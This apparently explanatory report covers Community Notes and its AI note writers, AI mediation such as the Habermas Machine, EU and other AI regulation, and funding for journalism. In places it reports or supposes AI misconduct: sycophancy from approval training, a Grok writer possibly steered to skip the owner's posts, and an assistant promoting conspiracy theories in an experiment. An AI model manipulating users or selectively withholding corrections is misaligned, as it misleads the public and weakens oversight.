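A signature or a credential can show who made a post, but readers may still need to know whether the post is true. On X, volunteers write short corrections called Community Notes, and other volunteers rate them. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta, TikTok and YouTube have adopted similar systems. Meta has also stopped using outside fact-checkers in the United States. Other projects use AI to help groups work out what they agree on.

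### How Community Notes selects a note

X shows a note only if enough contributors with different points of view rate it helpful, because a simple vote count could let the larger political side decide which corrections everyone sees. The software infers contributors' views from their past ratings, and in practice the main division it finds is between left and right.

*Community Notes by X*, an online explainer, describes how the software scores notes. A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The software treats each rating as a sum of four terms:

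rating = average + rater's leniency + note's quality + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The average covers all ratings of all notes, and a rater who likes almost everything has high leniency. The last term is positive when the rater and the note lean the same way, so it accounts for approval that comes from political agreement. Quality is the approval left over after the other terms. X's documentation sets the basic threshold for quality at 0.40.

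Suppose the average is 0.4 and every rater's leniency is 0. Nine in ten raters have a viewpoint of +1, and the rest have a viewpoint of −1. Two notes get these ratings:

| | Average rating from the majority | Average rating from the minority | Overall average | Quality | Note's viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Note B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 |

For note A, 0.4 + quality + viewpoint must equal 1, and 0.4 + quality − viewpoint must equal 0. Adding the two equations gives a quality of 0.1. Note B has no political lean, so its viewpoint term is 0 and its quality is 0.9 − 0.4, or 0.5. The notes are equally popular, but X would show only note B.

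In practice, the software has to estimate all these terms at once, and most contributors have rated only a few notes. To limit the influence of a handful of ratings, it pulls its estimate of each note's quality towards zero, with the largest effect on notes that have few ratings. If this pull were equivalent to adding five ratings that implied a quality of zero, note B would score 0.33 after ten ratings and 0.45 after fifty, so it would stay hidden until enough people had rated it.

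Opponents can share a false belief, so their agreement doesn't prove that a note is accurate. The notes do seem reliable on at least one subject, COVID-19 vaccines. Miller and colleagues cite a study that found 97 percent of notes about the vaccines entirely accurate. Accurate notes that fail because one side dislikes them may be a more common problem than inaccurate notes that pass.

### Effects on sharing, and notes nobody sees

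In *Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) tracked 40,074 posts from spring 2023 for which someone had proposed a note. They compared each post that got a visible note with a weighted mix of posts that had spread similarly but whose proposed notes never appeared. After a note appeared, the post gained 46 percent fewer reposts and 14 percent fewer views than the comparison. When the researchers treated the notes as if they had appeared an hour earlier, they found no effect during that hour, which suggests that the notes caused the drop.

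Over a post's lifetime, however, reposts fell by only 11 percent and views by 6 percent, because much of the sharing happened before the note appeared. University of Giessen's *Community-Based Fact-Checking Reduces the Spread of Misleading Posts on Social Media* describes a larger study with a similar pattern. Notes reduced later sharing by 61 percent but often appeared after the period when posts spread fastest. They also made users 94 percent more likely to delete their misleading posts. Another study, described in University of Rochester's *The most effective online fact-checkers?*, found a 32 percent increase.

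*Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found that half of the first notes on misleading health posts took more than 10.4 hours to appear, and that raters then typically needed another 7.2 hours to reach a verdict. About 88 percent of these notes never got a verdict, and *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found almost the same share for notes on all subjects. If someone falsely claimed that a town's hospital had closed its emergency department, most residents who saw the claim would probably never see a correction.

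A visible note can also disappear if later ratings lower its score. Columbia Journalism Review reports that a conspiracy channel on the messaging app Telegram asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate one note as unhelpful. The note stopped being shown after about a day. The timing doesn't prove that the subscribers caused this, but researchers found at least twenty other such appeals by this channel and another.

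### AI as a writer of notes

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run AI systems that propose notes. X sends these systems posts that users have flagged, either by requesting a note or by asking Grok whether a post is true. A new AI writer must pass automatic checks on its 50 most recent notes, such as whether the links work, before raters see any of its notes. Its daily limit then depends on how raters respond, with a maximum of 500 notes. Raters can see that AI wrote a note, and they judge it by the same rules as any other.

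*AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the R Street Institute, a think tank, found that in the first seven months of AI-written notes, X showed users 18.0 percent of AI notes and 8.9 percent of human notes. AI notes did better even on politics, where X showed 15.8 percent of them and 5.7 percent of human notes. But the comparison may overstate AI's advantage, because the AI systems wrote only about posts that users had already flagged, whereas people could write about any post.

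Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, avoided much of this problem by using AI and human notes on the same posts. They built an AI writer, ran it on X for three months, and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 by people. This time X showed a smaller share of the AI notes (13 percent) than of the human notes (18 percent). One likely reason is that the AI had to wait until enough users had flagged a post. Its notes usually came later than the human ones, and the typical AI note got 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the typical human note.

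To allow for this, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. AI notes then had slightly higher quality, 0.21 compared with 0.18. In the full set of ratings, left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning raters all preferred AI notes on average, though the preference was weakest on the right. Raters thought the AI notes had better sources and more neutral language.

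AI is worse than people at recognising when a post needs no correction. When raters criticised a note, they called it unnecessary in 37 percent of cases if AI wrote it and 26 percent if a person did. R Street Institute describes an AI note that correctly identified the origin of a cartoon character in a meme but missed that the post was a joke. Such mistakes do little harm to readers if the notes stay hidden, but they waste raters' time, which is already scarce.

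Since February 2026, X has also had Grok draft some Community Notes and revise them in response to contributors' suggestions. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, examined all 19,146 versions of these notes up to early May. The suggestions made the notes better, especially when they challenged a draft's main claim. But only 1.8 percent of these collaborative notes became visible, compared with 14.1 percent of notes written by AI alone and 9.0 percent of those written by people alone.

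Too few people took part. Half of the collaborative notes had five or fewer raters, and only 41 percent of the people who rated a first version came back for the second. About 5 percent of the suggestions objected to AI writing notes at all. Most of the collaborative notes were on posts that had no other note, so some may have failed because the posts were obscure or hard to check.

### Whether human raters still decide

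In autumn 2025, eight AI accounts wrote between 5 and 10 percent of the notes visible on X each day, according to Columbia Journalism Review. By May 2026, Indicator found, eight AI contributors were writing just over half. Indicator described the people behind such accounts as a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers, but the account that writes the most notes belongs to SpaceXAI, the company that runs X. Miller and colleagues, who work at SpaceXAI, report that this account, Community Writer, produced 52 percent of visible notes in June 2026.

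They argue that people remain in charge because human ratings determine which notes appear. The Community Writer has no special access to X's systems, and its notes are scored the same way as everyone else's. The scoring program and the ratings are public, so outsiders can check this.

But software now makes many of the decisions that come before the vote. In June, the widest of X's four feeds for AI writers contained 682,889 posts. One program selected 116,649 that it predicted could get a successful note. Grok models drafted notes for 76,787 of these. Other programs rejected most of the drafts, and the Community Writer submitted notes on 8,981 posts. Raters approved notes on 946. Some of the remaining posts got a note later, after more users had asked for one. The Community Writer also deletes its own notes when early ratings look bad, sometimes after only three ratings.

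People can still write a note about any post the Community Writer skips. A note needs about ten ratings to become visible, so the Community Writer avoids posts that too few people will see. This matters for local democracy because a false claim about one town's hospital could reach nearly everyone there and still have too small an audience on X for the software to write a note.

The system also depends on people continuing to volunteer. The number of visible notes rose 86 percent between September 2025, when AI writers started, and September 2026. If the Community Writer's share in September 2026 was the same as in June, everyone else produced about 11 percent fewer visible notes than a year earlier (0.48 × 1.86 is about 0.89). This is a rough estimate, and some of the decline may predate the AI writers, since Indicator found that the number of contributors was already shrinking in 2025.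 R Street Institute found no fall in the number of notes people wrote up to March 2026. Miller and colleagues suggest that people who see a good AI note feel no need to write their own, but they did not ask people about this.

The raters are not representative of the public. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) finds that a small group of very active raters can affect which notes succeed. Those who rated the collaborative notes had given an average of 936 ratings each and were more politically polarised than other raters.

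SpaceXAI trained one of its Grok models on what raters had found helpful. Training on approval can make an assistant sycophantic, but a note has to satisfy people who disagree with each other, so flattering one side would fail. A more likely danger is that Grok won't write notes on some posts that need them. If the company told Grok to leave posts by the company's owner alone, raters would have no notes to reject. SpaceXAI has published the Community Writer's code and prompts, which would help outsiders discover such an instruction, but a bias in the model itself would be harder to find.

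Human raters can therefore veto AI notes but have much less control over which subjects the notes cover. This is still more control than people have over an AI assistant's private answers, but it could shrink further. De and colleagues mention proposals for AI tools that would help people rate notes. If the same few models wrote the notes and advised the raters, the veto would offer little protection against mistakes the models share.

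### How the Habermas Machine finds common ground

Community Notes deals with factual claims, but voters who agree that deaths at a hospital have risen may still disagree about whether to close it. The Habermas Machine, named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, is an AI mediator for such disagreements. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described it in *Science* in 2024, after experiments with 5,734 people in Britain.

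Participants in small groups, typically of about five people, each privately wrote an opinion on a question of public policy. One language model used these opinions to draft several statements that the group might endorse. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts. A voting rule then combined the predicted rankings and picked the draft that most of the group would prefer to each of the others, if there was one.

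The participants then ranked the leading statements and wrote criticisms of them. The models used the criticisms to produce revised statements, and the group voted again. The second model only predicted which statements people would like, so its mistakes could affect which ones they saw, but the participants made the final choice.

Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Group members' views often moved closer together, and the revised statements incorporated the minority's criticisms as well as the majority's opinions. Tessler and colleagues found similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly chosen to resemble the British population.

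A preference of 56 percent is modest, and the human mediators were participants given the job, so the result is little evidence of how AI compares with a professional mediator. People's views may also have converged because a well-written statement persuaded them, and the experiments on AI conversation suggest that such changes fade quickly.

The machine doesn't teach people about the subject either. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that the machine only looks for common ground among participants who are already informed. If everyone in a group believed the same wrong figure for hospital deaths, the statement they agreed on could be based on that figure.

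Some critics object to the goal itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's argument that Habermas never thought discussion should be steered towards consensus. It also cites critics who worry that such software turns political conflicts into technical problems and bypasses the organisations that represent people. For example, a trade union that opposed closing a hospital might lose influence if officials consulted its members individually and published a statement most of them could tolerate.

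In a later paper, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), Tessler and colleagues define common ground more weakly, as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they deeply believe it. A mediator could also describe where a group disagrees and leave the decision to a vote. An older system, Pol.is, works more like this. Participants vote on one another's short statements, and software groups people who vote alike, so everyone can see what divides the groups and what they share.

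An AI mediator can process thousands of opinions, but people still have to find time to write them and read the results. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes giving each person an AI representative that deliberates on their behalf. These representatives resemble the AI delegates that Kulveit and colleagues suggest as a defence against gradual disempowerment. They would let busy people have a say, but those people would not hear their neighbours' reasons, which might have changed their minds.

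### Consultations that reached a government

No official decision depended on the Habermas Machine experiments, but governments have used simpler tools in real consultations. In 2015 Taiwan used Pol.is to consult the public about Uber. Supporters and opponents of the company agreed on several points, such as insurance for passengers, and the government included some of these points in the rules it adopted the next year. The software helped people find points of agreement, but officials and interest groups still negotiated the rules.

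In March 2024, about 450 randomly selected people in Taiwan joined an online assembly on fraud and false information, where they met in small groups with an automated moderator. They supported making platforms verify advertisers' identities, and a law passed that July requires this for online advertising. Scams were already a major political issue in Taiwan, so the law might have passed without the assembly.

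A consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, in early 2025 was larger but less closely tied to a decision. Nearly 8,000 residents voted on about 4,000 ideas for the area's future, and Google's AI summarised the results for officials planning the next 25 years. With so many popular ideas to choose from, officials could easily pick those they already liked. A consultation's influence would be easier to judge if the government said beforehand which decision the consultation would settle, and then explained any departure from the result.

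### Tools for checking claims and sources

AI writers on Community Notes are the most widely used of the new tools for shared fact-checking, and Grok's public replies serve a similar purpose. Other tools are research prototypes, such as Supernotes, which combines several proposed notes into one that should appeal to more people. Researchers tested it on recruited participants, not on a live platform.

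*Design Sketches* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the transition to advanced AI, outlines more capable tools. One would add notes to misleading content anywhere on the internet. Another would highlight sentences that persuade through rhetoric. A third would track how reliable a source has been, so that a reader could see, for example, whether a health minister's earlier claims about waiting times had proved true. In *AI tools for collective epistemics*, Forethought argues that if people could easily tell who was trustworthy, everyone would have more reason to be honest. It calls these ideas "early sketches". Some related projects from a 2025 fellowship are continuing.

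Ratings of whole news outlets already exist, but their coverage is limited. Li and Bakker checked the links cited in notes against Media Bias/Fact Check, a database of such ratings. It had ratings for 58 percent of the links in AI notes and 38 percent of those in human notes. Many of the unrated links led to social media. A tracker that rated individual speakers would need far more data. It would also have to decide which of their statements had proved false, which is much harder for a misleading argument than for a wrong number.

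Like AI assistants, these tools depend on other people's reporting. The R Street Institute found that AI-written notes often cited Reuters, the BBC and professional fact-checkers. When disputing facts, they also cited American statistical agencies more often than human-written notes did.

### Whether AI checkers would deepen reliance on AI

People who rely on AI to check claims may stop learning to check them themselves, like the driver in Oberman's model who can no longer find her own way. When a reader asked whether people would trust the models behind Forethought's tools not to be subtly biased, Forethought replied that this was important and that developers would partly learn the answer as they went. They could then correct the tools by changing the models or their instructions. Forethought also recommends testing models for "epistemic virtue", which would include honesty.

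That addresses the worry about bias better than the worry about dependence, because people could come to depend on even a perfectly fair checker. Giving people the final vote, as Community Notes does, helps more, but only if raters examine the evidence themselves. The Habermas Machine requires more effort from participants, who have to state an opinion and criticise a draft, whereas an AI representative would do both for them.

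Shared tools have an advantage over private ones because other people can check their answers. If an assistant misleads one person about her hospital, nobody else sees the answer. But a nurse who works there can correct a public note on the same subject, and researchers can study the whole record. A public checker may also reduce dependence on any single AI system among people who would otherwise ask an assistant and believe it.

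Researchers could give some readers a fact-checking tool for several months, take it away, and then compare how well they and other readers judge new claims without help. If the readers who had used the tool did worse, people would benefit from it only while they had access to a version they could trust.

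## Laws, payment for journalism and developers' commitments

Companies can ignore most of the tools described so far unless a law requires their use. Governments can also help keep reporters employed, since AI assistants and fact-checkers both rely on their work. The European Union (EU) has some of the most detailed rules, mainly in two laws. The AI Act covers AI systems and the models behind them, and the Digital Services Act covers online platforms and search engines.

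| Rule | Who must comply | Main duty | Largest fine, as a share of worldwide annual turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | Companies and public bodies that supply or use AI | Avoid harmful manipulation | 7% |
| AI Act, Article 50 | The same | Disclose AI and mark its output | 3% |
| AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Developers of models such as GPT and Claude | Document models and, for the most advanced, reduce systemic risks | 3% |
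| Digital Services Act, systemic risk rules | Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Assess and reduce risks to society | 6% |

### The ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5 of the AI Act has applied since February 2025. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, a practice is illegal only if it meets four conditions. Someone must supply or use an AI system. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Those techniques must impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a decision they otherwise would not have made. That decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

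The ban doesn't require anyone to intend the manipulation, so it could apply to an assistant that picked up manipulative techniques from its training data. This matters because training on users' approval can make an assistant sycophantic even if its developer doesn't want that. The European Commission's *Recital 29*, part of the law's preamble, adds that the harm may accumulate over time, as it would in Oberman's model of growing reliance on an adviser.

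The ban fits political influence less well. The recital mentions harm to people's health and finances in particular. If an assistant misled thousands of residents into supporting the closure of their hospital, the closure could damage their health, but a regulator would have to link the assistant's techniques to the residents' decisions, and those decisions to the harm. The most persuasive models in the experiments worked by supplying many facts, some of them false, and it is unclear whether that counts as a deceptive technique. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives much cruder examples, such as chatbots that encourage self-harm or violence.

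The Commission wants regulators to interpret the ban narrowly. That makes it harder for a government to treat an opponent's effective campaign as illegal manipulation, but it also means the ban will rarely affect ordinary political persuasion.

### When companies must disclose AI

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required chatbots to tell people they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious. Companies whose systems generate text, pictures, sound or video must mark the output so that software can detect it, for example with a watermark. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, gave companies until 2 December to start marking the output of systems already on the market. Anyone who uses AI professionally must visibly label deepfakes and AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest.

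Under the European Commission's *Article 50*, newspapers don't have to label AI-written text if a person has reviewed it or exercised editorial control over it, and a person or company takes editorial responsibility for it. The Commission's answers to common questions, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, explain that the reviewer must examine the substance, so correcting the spelling is not enough. If AI wrote an article about hospital deaths, an editor checked the facts and the newspaper took editorial responsibility, it would not have to tell readers that AI wrote it.

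This exemption may do more for human control than the label itself. Because an AI label can reduce readers' trust in a publisher, publishers have a reason to keep editors who can check facts. The rule helps preserve a newspaper's need for human judgement, which is part of what Kulveit and colleagues call implicit alignment. However, a regulator can't tell from a published article whether the editor studied it or only clicked "approve".

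Article 50 is a weak defence against covert accounts. People who run them to deceive the public have little reason to obey a labelling rule, and the law doesn't cover private individuals who post deepfakes in their spare time. The rule is more useful to honest companies that want to know what to do. More than 180 organisations have signed a voluntary code on how to mark and label AI content. Mondaq's *Commission Assesses Code Of Practice On Transparency Of AI-generated Content* reports that the Commission considers the code adequate, but won't treat a signature as conclusive proof that a company obeys the law.

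The final code is less demanding than the first draft. The National Law Review's *AI-Generated Content in the European Union* notes that showing people where content came from is now optional, and that a single kind of mark is enough for plain text that cannot carry a separate record. The rule for plain text seems realistic, since a thorough paraphrase can remove a text watermark. It also means someone who copies an assistant's paragraph into a letter may pass on text that nobody can trace.

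### What model developers must do about loss of control

The AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to document how the models work, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also address large-scale risks, including harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A voluntary code published in July 2025 sets out how they can do this.

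The code's description of harmful manipulation covers attempts to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers, so it suits threats to democracy better than Article 5 does. But the code defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. If a town's newspaper closed and its residents believed whatever one obedient assistant told them, they might lose control of their hospital, but this would not meet the definition because people could still direct the assistant.

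Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code. Elon Musk's company signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. Developers that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the law.

Competition could weaken these commitments. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, Uuk (2026) describes a July meeting at which the signatories and the Commission's AI Office discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, which would let a developer consider releasing a riskier model if its competitors had already released unsafe ones. The AI Office said developers could use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances, with evidence and safeguards. Competition could also weaken the limits on AI that Kulveit and colleagues propose.

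### Duties of large platforms

Under the Digital Services Act, very large platforms and search engines must assess at least once a year how their services, including their ranking algorithms, affect elections, public debate and people's rights. They must then reduce the risks they find and pay for an independent audit. They must also offer a feed not based on profiling the user. The experiments on X suggest that this choice has limited value.

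The same duties now matter for AI summaries and for assistants such as Grok that operate inside a platform. Regulation 2026/1744 makes the platform's risk assessment and audit the starting point for examining AI built into it. The AI Office can still investigate if it suspects the system breaks the AI Act.

The duty to protect public debate is the most relevant of these rules to the concern that people could lose influence over their institutions, but it is also among the vaguest. Platforms write the assessments themselves, and there is no agreed way to measure whether public debate has become worse. This vagueness could also encourage platforms to hide lawful but controversial posts to satisfy the Commission. The law gives some protection against this, since platforms must explain their decisions to the users affected and can challenge the Commission in court.

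### What regulators have enforced

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Digital Services Act. It found that X's paid verification badges misled users, that its advertising archive was inadequate, and that it obstructed researchers' access to public data. The obstruction affects measurement directly, because many studies of Grok and Community Notes depend on data from X. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into Grok after sexually explicit fake images spread on the platform. It also extended an older investigation to cover X's use of Grok to recommend posts.

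Enforcement against model developers began later, on 2 August 2026, when the AI Office gained the power to investigate and fine them. On 29 August it sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some concerned the safety of advanced models and whether independent experts had tested them. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the office can test a model itself.

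The office has few people to do this. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the new powers took effect. A panel of 60 independent scientists supports it. Employees of AI companies can also report violations through a whistleblower tool, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. Insiders may be the only people who notice a subtle change to an assistant's training, so this tool could be more useful than its size suggests.

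Foreign pressure may also discourage enforcement. After the EU announced an €890 million fine against Google under a competition law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened to retaliate. Researchers and campaigners urged the Commission to use its new powers early, and one told Soares that the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years.

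### American states and China

The United States has no comparable federal law, but several states require some disclosure. Since 2019 California has banned people from using a bot to influence a vote if they intend to mislead others about its artificial identity. The law targets covert political accounts more directly than Article 50 does, but to enforce it the state has to find the operators, who may be abroad. Since January 2026 California has also required companion chatbots to disclose that they are machines if a reasonable person could be misled. When the operator knows that a user is a child, the chatbot must remind the child of this at least every three hours. People harmed by a violation can sue the company, so enforcement doesn't depend entirely on officials.

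China requires more of platforms. Since September 2025, AI services there have had to add visible labels and hidden records to their output, and platforms have had to check for those records and label content that appears to be AI-generated. These rules address the gaps in labelling that Indicator's audits found on Western platforms.

China's rules on human-like AI services, in force since July 2026, also address dependence. A draft from December 2025 barred companies from making emotional dependence or the replacement of human company a design goal, and required them to remind users to take a break after two hours. Few other rules address the process in Oberman's model so directly. But the draft also banned content that the authorities consider a threat to national security, which would add to China's existing political rules for chatbots. The rules may therefore protect Chinese users from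 companies that want to keep them talking, while leaving them less protected from government control over what they hear.

### Payment from AI companies

Disclosure rules don't fund reporting, such as finding out how many patients died on a hospital ward. Some publishers now earn money by licensing their articles to AI companies. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2024 that OpenAI's deal with News Corp, which owns the newspaper, could be worth more than $250 million over five years, including credit for OpenAI's products. The *Journal* later reported that Amazon would pay the *New York Times* $20 million to $25 million a year.

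These large sums are a small share of the publishers' income. Fifty million dollars is about 0.6 percent of News Corp's annual revenue, and Amazon's payment is at most about 1 percent of the *New York Times*'s. Local newspapers each have much less to offer and less money to spend on negotiations. A publisher that came to depend on such payments might hesitate to investigate the company making them. Because most contracts are secret, readers can't judge how much pressure there is.

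Governments can require technology companies to pay for news, but the companies may respond by removing it. Under a Canadian law passed in 2023, Google agreed to pay news organisations 100 million Canadian dollars a year, while Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada. The law was meant to support journalism, but people who got their local newspaper's reporting mainly through Facebook could lose access to it.

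### Refusing AI summaries without leaving search

A publisher can't bargain well with an AI company if it can't refuse to let the company use its articles. Google's search engine and its AI summaries use the same software to collect pages. Publishers could keep their articles out of the summaries by blocking previews, but that also removed the short extracts that encourage people to click on ordinary search results. They could avoid the summaries completely by leaving Google's search engine, but few could afford to.

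Competition authorities in Britain and the EU have taken up this problem. In October 2025 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority gave Google a legal status that lets the authority set rules for its search business. In January 2026 it proposed letting publishers keep their content out of AI summaries while remaining in search results, and requiring Google to credit the content it does use. In December 2025 the European Commission opened an antitrust investigation into whether Google uses publishers' work for AI summaries without paying them appropriately, and without letting them refuse and still appear in search.

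The right to refuse would help most when a newspaper has information nobody else has. If only the local paper had the hospital's death figures, Google would need its permission to summarise the article. But if ten newspapers reported the same story and nine refused, Google could still summarise the tenth. Publishers might do better by negotiating together, although competition law often limits this. The right to refuse gives a government little power over what newspapers print, which is an advantage over direct subsidies.

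### Court rulings on training data

Publishers and authors have also sued over the use of their work to train models. American courts have disagreed about whether this is "fair use", which copyright law permits without payment. In February 2025 a federal judge ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had used material from the publisher Thomson Reuters to build a competing legal research tool. In June another judge, William Alsup, ruled that Anthropic could train its models on books it had bought, but not keep a library of pirated ones. Anthropic then agreed to pay about $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 for each of some 500,000 books.

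Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided a similar case in Meta's favour because the authors had presented too little evidence of harm. He suggested that other authors could win if they showed that AI output was flooding the market for their work. Newspapers might be able to make that argument if AI summaries replace visits to their sites.

A Munich court ruled in November 2025 that OpenAI had infringed copyright because its models had memorised song lyrics and could reproduce them. But copyright protects the wording of a text, not the facts in it. If a reporter spends three months establishing that 14 patients died, an AI assistant can generally report the number in different words without infringing copyright. Court victories may therefore bring publishers money for their archives without funding new investigations.

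### Public and charitable funding

Public funding can support reporting even if nobody can sell it. In July 2025 the US Congress cancelled about $1.1 billion meant to fund public broadcasting for two years. Zuckerman (2026) writes in *Civic Information Architecture* that the defunding of public media has left some of the country's poorest communities knowing even less about local politics.

Zuckerman finds some hope in donors who support local journalism and in experiments with new kinds of ownership. The largest such effort, Press Forward, began in 2023 with a pledge of more than $500 million over five years. That is about $100 million a year, less than a fifth of the annual federal funding that public broadcasters lost.

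When a government funds journalism, a minister who dislikes the coverage can threaten to withdraw the money. Governments can reduce this danger by fixing budgets for many years, distributing money by a formula or letting an independent board decide, but such protection has limits. In the United States, Congress approved money for broadcasters two years in advance to shield them from political pressure, then later voted to take it away. Donors can also withdraw their money, but a newspaper with several donors doesn't depend on any one of them.

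### What developers promise

AI companies have their own rules about manipulation. Their safety frameworks describe which dangerous abilities they will test for and what they will do if they find them. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework, covering models that could substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. In April that year, OpenAI had removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks, saying it would deal with it through its rules for models and for customers.

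Some AI developers have written rules for how their assistants should behave in everyday use. OpenAI's *Model Spec* tells its models not to pursue an agenda of their own and to help users reach their own conclusions. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says Claude should be even-handed on political questions and persuade people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument. Under the constitution, Claude may write code for someone who doesn't want to learn programming, but should avoid encouraging a dependence that the person would not endorse on reflection. Sharma and colleagues used a similar standard to look for situational disempowerment in conversations with Claude.

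Companies have tested some of these promises themselves. In November 2025 Anthropic gave several models pairs of requests that approached the same subject from opposite political sides, and had Claude judge whether the two answers were equally helpful. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94 percent for even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro 97 percent and GPT-5 89 percent. Anthropic published the test, so others can repeat it with a different judge. A high score doesn't show that a model's answers were accurate, since both answers in a pair could be equally misleading.

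Tests by outsiders have had less favourable results. Claude Opus 4.6 still promoted conspiracy theories in Costello and colleagues' experiment, although its developer had just published rules against manipulation. Most of the assistants that NPR tested suggested candidates when pressed. Written rules evidently don't guarantee that assistants will comply, but they give outsiders a standard to test against.

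Promises about users' dependence are harder for outsiders to check, because only the company can follow the same user over months of conversations. The rules also leave much power with the companies. When Anthropic or OpenAI decides what counts as an even-handed answer about a hospital closure, that decision applies to everyone who asks its model, and the company can change it without a vote.

### Whether anyone measures human influence

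None of these measures requires anyone to find out how much influence people have, so a newspaper could comply with every rule while software chose all its subjects. A company can comply with Article 50 by marking AI-generated content, and with the code for general-purpose models by testing what a model can do. Licensing deals cover articles and payment.

Regulators could ask for more relevant information. The exemption for reviewed text could require publishers to record what editors checked and changed, and how often they rejected a draft. A health ministry could report how many of its decisions changed after people objected. These records would be imperfect, because staff could fill them in carelessly and a low rejection rate may only mean that the drafts were good. Forcing newspapers to give their records to a ministry would also let it intimidate them, so it would be safer to send the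 records to an independent researcher.

People outside government and industry could also help decide what to measure. In *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) had members of the public read short stories about ten possible harms from AI in the media, including loss of control and overreliance. Participants then proposed who should act and how. The researchers combined similar ideas, leaving 228 proposals, which a second group rated for agreement and priority. The researchers used language models to write the stories and to condense the results into one-page summaries for policymakers. An expert on the team checked the summaries, but policymakers received the participants' views only as a model had summarized them.
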